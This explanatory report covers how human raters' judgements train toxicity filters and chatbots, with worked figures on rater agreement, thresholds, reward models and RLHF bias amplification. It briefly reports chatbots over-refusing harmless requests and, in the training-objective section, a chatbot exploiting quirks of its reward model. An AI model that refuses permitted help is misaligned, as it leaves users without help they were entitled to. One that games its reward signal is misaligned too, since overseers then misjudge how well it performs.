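# Human feedback for filtering toxic language in chatbots and on social media, and whether it makes them safer

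## What raters judge and what "safer" can mean

Social media platforms and chatbot makers use automated systems to limit abusive language, and they rely on people to teach those systems what abusive language is. On a platform, the system is usually a classifier, a model that scores how likely each text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or hateful. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the platform removes the text or sends it to a person. In a chatbot, people's judgements shape the replies themselves through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers call an automated system "human-in-the-loop" when people label its training data, review its uncertain cases or correct its decisions. Whether those people make platforms and chatbots safer depends on how they judge and on what "safer" means.

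Raters from different groups can judge the same comment differently. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues collected ratings of a news site comment that read, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Five ratings came from people who identify as LGBTQ and five from a control pool of people who identify as neither LGBTQ nor African American. Four of the five control ratings were "toxic" or worse, but none of the LGBTQ ratings were. A hurried reader may think the commenter is afraid of gay relatives, while a reader who has known that fear sees concern for them. This is an extreme case, picked by the researchers from the hundred comments with the widest gaps. The LGBTQ and control pools differed by at least a full point on a four-point scale for about one comment in eight.

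Raters can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe even when it contains no rude language. In one test conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and then asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that Millennial raters as a group judged this reply unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. Both judgments make sense, because changing the subject avoids a quarrel but leaves a false claim unchallenged.

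### Who the raters are

A rater is anyone who judges text for toxicity or compares chatbot replies. Much of the research data comes from crowd workers, whom a vendor or an online marketplace pays to do batches of short tasks. Goyal and colleagues' vendor recruited English speakers in the United States aged 18 to 35, gave them 50 screening questions, and kept only those who got at least three quarters right. Normally, three to five crowd workers rate each item.

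Contracted moderators do the daily work, often for outsourcing firms in countries such as India and the Philippines. They read posts that software or users have flagged and apply the platform's rules. Specialist staff inside the companies write those rules and check other people's work. Their judgments can differ a good deal from the crowd's. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had both groups judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer (the flat-earth exchange is one of them). The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed in 34% of the conversations. The experts were usually stricter; they alone called 30% of the conversations unsafe, while the crowd alone called 4% unsafe. This doesn't show who was right, because the experts know the policy better but the crowd is closer to the people who will use the chatbot.

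Users are raters too when they report a post or press thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's answer. Nobody trains them or gives them a definition to apply, and the feedback includes only the judgments of those who choose to respond.

These people are involved at four points. Before a system goes live, raters label the examples it learns from. Once it is running, moderators review posts that users report and posts whose scores fall in the uncertain middle range. When someone appeals against a removal, a person may decide the case again; in the European Union, the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to run a complaints process. Staff also relabel a sample of past decisions to measure how often the classifier and the moderators are wrong. Mistakes matter most at the labelling stage, because a classifier that has learned a mistaken pattern repeats it on every text that fits, while a moderator's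 mistake affects one post.

### Toxicity and hate speech

There is no objective test for whether a sentence is toxic, so in practice the definition depends on the instructions given to raters and how they read them. The best-known instructions belong to Civil Comments, an archive of nearly two million comments from news sites, and to the Perspective API, Google's service for scoring comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe the task in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Raters label each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The instructions define a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion. Raters therefore have to predict how other people would react, and they aren't asked whether the comment is true, legal or damaging in the long run.

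Other projects ask their raters to look for different things. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a collection of French texts, defines content as toxic if it can cause distress and make people feel unwelcome, uncomfortable or unsafe, which can include explicit sexual content. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) also counts sarcastic jabs and jokes at someone's expense as toxic. The wording of the instructions can decide how a comment is rated. One comment in Goyal and colleagues' study described homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour. LGBTQ raters marked it toxic every time, and control raters never did. Because the comment is flat in tone and contains no swearing, a rater looking for rudeness can let it pass, but would find that harder if asked whether it makes people feel unwelcome.

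*Combating Toxic Language* (2025) notes that a broad definition of toxicity risks catching harmless text, while a narrow one may miss toxicity that is only implied. Even a carefully worded definition can leave raters unsure. The *ToxiFrench* raters wondered whether a stance on immigration was toxic or just one they disagreed with, and how to treat insults that seemed to be responses to harassment.

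Hate speech is a narrower category than toxic language. It attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation, so "You are an idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. *ModelCitizens* (2025) treats hate speech as one part of toxic language, alongside abuse and stereotyping. Goyal and colleagues asked raters a separate question about "identity attack", a category close to hate speech that they defined as "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out that the field often groups hate speech, harassment, profanity and incivility together, which makes results from different datasets hard to compare.

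For chatbots, the question is usually even wider. Aroyo and colleagues asked about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of company policy, and one "Yes" was enough to make a reply unsafe. A polite reply to a flat-earther can therefore be rated unsafe for misinformation alone. According to Oesterling and colleagues, these instructions also didn't make clear whether changing the subject was a good enough response, though the experts labelled it safe.

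### Measuring the filter and the raters

Researchers test a classifier against reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. A reference label is usually the majority vote of the raters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) counts a Civil Comments comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. By that rule, 7.6% of 1.25 million comments are toxic.

Two numbers then describe the classifier. Precision is the share of flagged or removed texts that really break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the system catches. If 10,000 comments include 760 toxic ones, and a filter flags 1,000 comments, 600 of them toxic, its precision is 60% and its recall is 79%. Raising the threshold so that the filter flags only 400 comments, 360 of them toxic, increases precision to 90% but reduces recall to 47%. The choice between the two settings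 depends on whether it is worse to flag 400 harmless comments at the lower threshold or to miss 400 toxic ones at the higher threshold.

Both figures depend on the raters' judgement. If only the control pool had voted on the comment about gay family members, its reference label would be "toxic", and leaving it up would lower a filter's recall. Leaving it up would have counted as correct if only the LGBTQ pool had voted.

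Prevalence is the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content. Companies estimate it by sampling views and having the content labelled. One hateful post with a million views adds far more to prevalence than a thousand hateful posts that nobody opened. The 7.6% above is a share of comments, so it is not a prevalence in this sense. Removal counts don't measure prevalence either, because they can rise when the filter improves or when people post more abuse.

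The reliability of the raters needs its own measure, and the percentage of comments they agree on overstates it. Most comments are harmless, so two people who each flag a few at random will agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Suppose two raters each flag 10 comments out of 100 and give the same verdict on 90. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.44.

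| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If each had flagged at random, both would flag a given comment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

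kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, 0.44 is a fairer description than 90% because both raters flagged only 5 of the 15 comments in the table that either one flagged.

The percentage of cases on which raters agree means little unless we know how much of the text was toxic. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 exchanges with chatbots. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, and they agreed on 92.57%, with a kappa of 0.664. The two raters of the Balkan-language comments agreed on 94%, only slightly more, but their kappa was 0.87. These figures imply chance agreement of only about 54%, as expected when toxic comments are common in the sample.

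Kappa depends on how many disagreements there are and of which type, but not on which comments they fall. Yue proved that an automated labeller with a kappa of 0.9 against the crowd could still show toxicity rising clearly as replies get deeper in a thread, even though the crowd's labels show a slight fall. By the same logic, a filter could agree very well with its raters overall but make most of its mistakes on posts by one small group.

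### Four meanings of "safer"

The claim that human feedback makes a system safer can mean four things: less toxic text, fewer wrongful removals and refusals, equal treatment of groups, or less harm to people.

Less toxic text is the easiest sense of "safer" to measure. It is measured on a platform by the prevalence of toxic content, and for a chatbot by the share of replies that raters or a classifier label toxic. But a useless system can do well on either measure, since a platform that deleted every post and a chatbot that refused every request would both score perfectly.

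That strategy leads to wrongful removals and refusals. A filter's wrongful removals lower its precision. Chatbots over-refuse when they reject a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) collects accounts from people who use chatbots for mental health support. One user was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, but the chatbot mistook this for a request for medical advice and referred the user to a doctor. Participants described feeling frustrated, insulted and watched.

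Equal treatment is about whether a filter makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Borkan and colleagues call a classifier biased if its performance varies between groups. They tested two versions of Perspective's toxicity model on 77,000 artificial sentences that were plainly toxic or plainly harmless. A good model should give a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" a lower toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. The initial version got that order right 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, and a later version 91%. Equal treatment is not enough either, because a filter could perform equally badly for every group.

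Less harm to people is presumably the purpose of the other three, and it is the hardest to observe because raters see a text but not its effect on the reader. Even polite text can hurt people. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, asked four people with lived experience of disability to judge the replies of three language models. Open toxicity was rare. Stereotyping was the most common fault, followed by harmful advice, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Toxicity classifiers do not flag such replies. The child safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) consistently judged refusals harmful too, because a young person who already feels unsupported may conclude that no help exists. The people affected do not all agree, however. Kappa among the *DisaBench* raters averaged 0.31, and on replies that might express pity it was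 0.09, close to chance.

A single change can improve some of these measures and worsen others. When a platform lowers its threshold for removing posts, it removes more toxic text but also more harmless text. If the classifier scores one group's harmless posts too high, that group loses more of them than others do. The change reduces harm to people only if the removed posts would have hurt them more than the removals did, and precision, recall and prevalence don't measure that.

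An assessment of safety should include raters, who can be harmed by reading abuse so that others don't have to. The problem is worst for in-group raters, who belong to the group that a text is about or aimed at. They may be best placed to recognise an attack, but they are also its targets. Goyal and colleagues drew only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6, and gave raters access to a chatroom for support. Kim and colleagues limited sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let raters pass categories that distressed them to someone else. Contracted moderators have to work through whatever is in the queue and usually have much less say, and some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

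## How rater votes become a social media filter

A filter starts with a written policy and a collection of posts. Raters vote on the posts, the votes become labels, and engineers train a classifier to predict labels for posts that nobody has rated. The platform then chooses the classifier scores at which it removes a post or sends it to a reviewer, and the reviewers' decisions can be used to train the next version. Bias can enter at every step, sometimes without any rater making a mistake.

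The best-documented case is Perspective API. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and let websites use it for free. A site sends a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was handling 500 million requests a day. The service closes on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service.

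### The policy and the posts

Perspective's policy was its one-sentence definition of toxicity, and the wording varied. In one version, a toxic comment is likely to make "people" leave a discussion. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* uses "someone", and Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a conference for data engineers, use "you". A thick-skinned rater might well answer "no" to the "you" version and "yes" to the others.

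*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, found a bigger discrepancy. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the rating instructions accepted either one. Raters could therefore label a rude remark toxic even if nobody would leave over it. The review also cites evidence that toxic posts hold some readers' attention, which makes leaving a poor test of toxicity.

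A longer policy leaves less to the rater's judgment. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier that OpenAI built to moderate text going into and coming out of its language models. The policy counts threats against a group and derogatory stereotypes as hateful, but not neutral mentions of the group or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. Staff met regularly to discuss borderline cases and then rewrote the instructions. This makes raters more consistent, but they are applying the policy writers' view rather than their own.

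Next, someone has to choose the posts. The Civil Comments archive contains comments from about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. A good deal of it is about Canadian politics. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), researchers dropped comments containing "Trudeau" or "Canada" from later batches to reduce the amount of material on that subject. A classifier trained on the archive will work best on arguments from those years and places.

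Random sampling is also wasteful when abuse is rare. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.017% of the prompts they sampled, so a rater would have to read nearly 6,000 prompts to find one. Many teams therefore use an existing model to choose what raters see. *Annotator in the Loop* used a model's scores to select comments for raters because it needed examples of qualities such as curiosity and respect. Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some comments so that raters would often see mentions of identity. This saves money, but if the existing model gives low scores to some kind of abuse, raters will seldom see it and the new classifier will have little chance to learn it.

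The choice of training posts can skew a filter even when every label is right. Jigsaw audited its raters' labels and still found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. The Civil Comments archive has a milder version of this imbalance. Raters judged 8% of all its comments toxic, but 28% of those that mention gay people. A classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity will do better on such data than one that ignores it.

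To remedy this, Jigsaw added harmless comments containing the affected words. Borkan and colleagues found that this worked mainly for short comments, where Jigsaw had added the most, and made much less difference across the whole archive. Scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

### From votes to a label

Each comment in the archive went to between three and ten raters, except for a few that went to far more. Almost 9,000 people took part, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Yue found that 66% of the comments had four raters.

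Rating projects also need a way to catch careless work. When raters labeled the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw used for earlier research, about one question in ten was a hidden test with a known answer. The blogger Rob (2017) explains that raters could continue only while they kept getting these right. Such tests catch people who click at random, but if a test comment is open to dispute, they also remove people who sincerely disagree with the answer key.

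One usual way to combine the votes is to keep the share of raters who voted "toxic", so that seven votes out of ten become 0.7. The other is to record only "toxic" or "not toxic", with one half as the cutoff. According to the dataset card for Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, the Civil Comments data contains the shares, and Jigsaw's public competition counted a share of 0.5 or more as toxic. A two–two tie among four raters therefore counts as toxic.

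So few votes leave a lot to luck. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a certain comment toxic. By the half-or-more rule its label should be "not toxic". But the chance that at least two of four randomly chosen raters call it toxic is

1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.35

With ten raters, the chance of at least five such votes is still 15%. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings for 1,983 of Jigsaw's comments and judged five per comment enough to capture meaningful disagreement. That finding is about patterns across many comments and doesn't show that five votes settle a close case.

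More votes from the same kind of people won't correct for a skewed pool. The comment about fearing for gay family members scores 0.8 with the control pool's votes alone and 0.4 once the LGBTQ pool's votes are added. This changes the majority label from "toxic" to "not toxic", but an engineer couldn't tell from either label that the two pools disagreed.

Jigsaw's raters also judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to. "They got what they deserved" is harmless under a report of a cup final and vicious under a report of a shooting, but the raters would have seen the same words in both cases.

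### The classifier and its score

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw trained a later version of Perspective. The model first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, using ordinary web pages and a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments. It then trained on 38 million records that people had labelled for toxicity. These records came from comments that websites had sent to Perspective. Some were translated, and English was the most common language.

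Training consists of adjusting the model to reduce a penalty, known as the loss. If t is the label and p is the model's score, the loss for one comment is

loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

For a comment with a label of 0.7, the loss is lowest, about 0.61, when the model's score is also 0.7. A score of 0.99 would raise the loss to 1.39. Training on vote shares therefore teaches the model to predict how raters would split. A majority vote turns the same 0.7 into 1, so any score below 1 increases the loss.

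Jigsaw's documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, told developers to read the score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic, so a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that eight out of ten people would find it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to fit a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. In that dataset, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a comment is toxic. On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 4 × 8/92, or roughly a 26% chance. The score also does not measure severity, since a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a threat that half the raters miss.

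A score can also mean different things in different languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in any other language tested, whatever the content. Hartmann and colleagues mention an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 and whose English equivalent scored 0.97. They add that outsiders cannot tell whether such gaps come from the raters, their instructions or the choice of text, because Jigsaw documented none of these well enough.

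Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the text had not changed. A website's filter could suddenly have become more lenient, even with a carefully chosen threshold.

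### Thresholds and the review queue

Jigsaw supplied scores, and each website decided how to use them. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, which documents an add-on for news sites, gives a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the software warns the commenter and rejects the comment. "You are an idiot", which Jigsaw scored at 0.8, would be exactly at the threshold. The forum software Discourse let its customers choose between Perspective's general toxicity score and a stricter one for severe toxicity. At the default settings, Discourse flagged "I f*****g love you man" when using the general score but not when using the severe one.

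A site with human reviewers can use two thresholds. It might publish comments that score below 0.4, remove those above 0.95 and send the rest to the reviewers. Widening the middle band leaves fewer decisions to software alone, but the site has to pay reviewers for every extra comment.

An invented example shows how much work reviewers may face. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 1% are toxic. Its classifier catches 90% of the toxic comments (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). For simplicity, each flagged comment goes to one reviewer, who is right 85% of the time.

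| | Toxic | Harmless | Total | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | | |
| Classifier flags | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15% | 90% |
| Reviewers remove, if their errors are independent | 7,650 | 7,425 | 15,075 | 51% | 76.5% |
| Reviewers remove, if they share the classifier's errors | 7,650 | 19,800 | 27,450 | 28% | 76.5% |

Of the comments the classifier flags, 85% are harmless, because there are 99 harmless comments for every toxic one. On a test set that was half toxic, only 5% of the comments it flagged would be harmless. Accuracy figures from datasets that researchers have enriched with abuse can therefore overstate how well a classifier would work on social media.

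Reviewers release 42,075 harmless comments, which raises precision from 15% to about 51%. They also release 1,350 toxic ones by mistake, so recall drops from 90% to 76.5%. At half a minute per comment, the review takes nearly 490 hours.

These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, meaning that reviewers are right 85% of the time even on comments the classifier got wrong. Often the errors won't be independent, because the classifier learned from human raters, and a comment that misled them, such as a slur used affectionately within a group, may also mislead a reviewer from a similar background. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the wrongly flagged comments as harmless, as in the last row of the table, precision falls to 28% and the site removes 19,800 harmless comments instead of 7,425.

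The dependence can also help the site. A classifier that reacts to the word "gay" makes mistakes that most people would spot at once. If reviewers recognised 95% of the harmless comments, precision would rise to 76%. To find out which case applies, the site must have a sample of flagged comments judged again by people who have seen neither the score nor the first decision.

Even good reviewers don't make a biased classifier fair. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flagged African-American English too often. Suppose a site's classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments in that dialect and 5% of other harmless comments, and reviewers release 85% of the wrongly flagged comments in each group. Wrongful removals fall to 1.5% for the dialect and 0.75% for the rest, but speakers of the dialect still lose harmless comments at twice the rate of other users.

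### New labels from reviews and appeals

The site can also cheaply use decisions from the review queue as training labels, since it has already paid for them. But in the invented example, nearly half of the comments that reviewers removed were harmless when errors were independent, and 72% were harmless when errors were shared. If the site trained the next classifier directly on these decisions, it would learn many of the old classifier's mistakes as if they were correct. It would be safer to collect several votes on part of the queue before using it for training.

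The queue also omits comments that the classifier passed. In the example, 1,000 of the 941,500 published comments are toxic, so a random check would find about one in every 940. User reports find some of them with less effort, but an organised group can flood the queue by reporting posts from people it dislikes.

Appeals correct wrongful removals for users who persist. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes how Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews appeals against the company's decisions, overturned the removal of an Instagram post that showed homophobic slurs in Arabic. The person who posted it had not meant to stir up hatred. The board has received more than a million cases and can decide only a few. A ruling helps other users only if Meta relabels similar posts or rewrites the rule.

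Engineers can also choose new posts for labelling on purpose. In active learning, they pick the posts whose labels are likely to teach the classifier most. OpenAI's 2022 classifier is a well-described early example. Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of real traffic, scored it with the current model and selected posts for the raters in three ways:

- at random, so that part of the data still resembled ordinary traffic;
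- from posts with high scores, which were likely to be violations;
- from posts with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

For rare categories, this method found up to 22 times as many violations as random selection. If raters found 17 hateful threats in 100,000 random prompts, they might find as many as 370 in the same number of prompts chosen this way.

Only the random stream of posts sent to raters can turn up abuse that the model confidently scores as harmless. Without it, the model's own scores would determine which posts raters label, and the model would be trained only on the kinds of posts it already partly recognizes. The stream is still tempting to cut, because it finds missed abuse slowly and most of the posts in it are dull.

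OpenAI's staff also checked the raters' work by auditing each category separately, rather than relying on the overall rate of agreement. For each category, they took ten posts that raters had marked as violations and ten that the model scored above 0.5. To find wrong labels in the existing data, they split it in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. They audited some of the posts where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, they had all the disputed posts relabelled.

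Some skew remained after these steps. An early version of the classifier confidently labeled the words "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial sentences in which the same insult was aimed either at a group of people or at an object such as a "black blanket". The classifier's score on hateful content then rose from 0.417 to 0.551, without any change to the raters' votes, on a combined measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect.

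### Models that read the policy

Changing the policy for a conventional classifier means collecting new votes and training it again. In the newer design, a language model checks each post against a written policy, which people can change by editing the text. Boicel quotes OpenAI's early promise that GPT-4 could "adapt instantly to policy updates", though in her informal tests the model treated slurs against different groups inconsistently.

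Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) built one such system, SafePhi, on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and they print its prompt in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*. The prompt assigns the model the role of a policy expert, then gives the safety policy and the text to judge. The model's answer must begin with "Safe" or "Unsafe", and an "Unsafe" answer must list the violated categories on the next line.

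Website operators have begun to use general language models in the same way. In a 2026 discussion of Perspective's closure, Discourse staff said customers were using the company's AI triage feature, which can be adapted to each community. One forum owner there had found an older Gemini model inadequate and was advised to try a newer one. A site can now use its own definition of toxicity, which Perspective never offered.

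Hartmann and colleagues observe that with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as toxic, instead of the raters. One employee may write that prompt in an afternoon, without the record of disagreement that raters' votes leave. Hartmann and colleagues also found that prompts are versioned no more carefully than the older models were.

Raters still have plenty to do, starting with labelling the texts used to train many of these models. Machlovi and colleagues trained SafePhi on about 237,000 texts from ten older datasets that people had labelled. They first tried a ShieldGemma-style policy prompt, but the scores became much less reliable when they combined the safety rules in one text, so they included the combined policy in SafePhi's training. SafePhi then scored 0.89 on a measure that balances precision and recall, against 0.77 for OpenAI's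 moderation model and 0.74 for Llama Guard. But SafePhi had an advantage because the test texts came from the same ten datasets as its training texts.

Machlovi and colleagues merged those datasets by sorting every original category into "safe" or "unsafe", so the old judgements carried over. The unsafe group includes slurs used without contempt and words that merely have the same spelling as a slur. A model may therefore be asked to apply a policy that forbids only attacks on people after being trained on labels that treat the word itself as the offence. Some labels are also odd. One dataset's label makes "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" unsafe, so SafePhi's answer of "safe" counts as an error.

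Second, a site needs people's votes to decide how strict the model should be. Yue gave language models the same question and definitions that the Civil Comments raters had used. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of the comments, while the raters had flagged 7.6%. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, rated 57% of them as more likely toxic than not. Yue could match Qwen's rate to the raters' by raising its threshold, but only because the raters had already voted. A site that writes a new policy has no such votes, so its staff must have people label a sample of posts under the new wording before they can tell whether the model or the policy is too strict.

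## How rater choices train a chatbot

A social media filter judges text that somebody has already written, whereas a chatbot's makers try to use people's judgements to shape what the chatbot writes. They can filter the text the model first learns from, and pay people to write example replies and compare the model's replies, often with separate comparisons for harmlessness. Once the chatbot is in use, a classifier trained on people's labels can also check what users type and what the chatbot answers.

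### Filtering and imitation

A chatbot begins as a language model that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. If the collection contains abuse, the model learns to produce it. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, an engineering manager at Jigsaw, says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used Perspective to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data. People who rated comments for Perspective have therefore influenced chatbots as well.

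Vasserman warned that developers can easily remove too much text. Some groups are harassed so much online that deleting toxic text also deletes much of what people write about them, and the model may then be unable to discuss them. If a filter reproduced the Civil Comments votes perfectly, its deletion rate for comments that mention gay people would be more than three times its overall rate.

After pretraining, the model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, so people show it how to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, choosing people who did well on a test of spotting harmful text and of sensitivity to different groups' preferences. They wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts, and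 the model learned to imitate them. The model also copies the contractors' tone and phrasing, so if they apologise at length before declining a request, it will too.

### The reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to collect judgements about which of two replies is better than to have experts write good ones. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking four replies gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one.

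Engineers use these pairs to train a reward model. It is usually a language model altered so that it produces a single number, the reward r, instead of text. The difference between two rewards predicts how often raters will prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted preference for A is 73%. Training reduces the loss

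loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where log is the natural logarithm. If the rater did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the difference becomes −1 and the loss rises to 1.31.

Only the difference between the two replies' rewards matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. This makes the reward a limited measure of safety. A rater who finds both replies disgusting may still pick one, and the reward model learns only that it was better than the other.

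Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had learned from, and 70% of the choices of contractors left out of the training. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have. But everyone in this test came from one small, screened team, and the general public may choose differently.

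For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic gave its raters more freedom, letting crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers first reviewed the workforce, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Other developers still use this dataset. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports more than 500 public reward models trained on it, and some 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026.

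### The training objective

In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, π is the chatbot in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The first term pushes the chatbot towards replies with high rewards. The second penalizes it for drifting from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift by averaging log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the chatbot's replies. The weight β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, from its reward.

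The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that raters have compared. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the chatbot was exploiting that reward model's quirks instead of improving.

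This check can't catch a fault that both halves share, such as a prejudice common among the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working under the same conditions may also distort raters' judgments in the same way, and that these distortions could plausibly carry through training into the chatbot's behaviour.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train the chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected replies, a method called direct preference optimization. In theory, this method has the same optimum as the objective above, so a skew in the raters' choices would affect the chatbot in the same way.

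### How a small skew grows

Suppose raters see pairs of replies with the same content, one in standard English and the other in African-American English. They choose the standard reply 60 times out of 100. The split is invented, though experiments on raters suggest that such a leaning is realistic. The reward model's average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.6, which gives

gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405

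Rafailov and colleagues also give the exact solution of the training objective. At the optimum, the probability of each reply is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. For two replies, this means

final odds = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to use either dialect and β is 0.1, the final odds of the standard reply are e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The chatbot would give that reply 98% of the time, although raters chose the other one 40% of the time.

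| Penalty weight β | Odds of a standard-dialect reply | Share of replies in standard dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

A weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split only because the starting odds were even. If the starting model already favoured standard English by three to one, the odds would be 4.5 to 1 at a weight of 1 and 173 to 1 at a weight of 0.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the standard method in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Even a reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would leave a bias, because the penalty ties the chatbot to a starting model that has its own biases. Removing the penalty is worse, since a 51–49 split among raters then becomes 100–0. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and *From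 RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it most affects groups with little presence in the comparison data.

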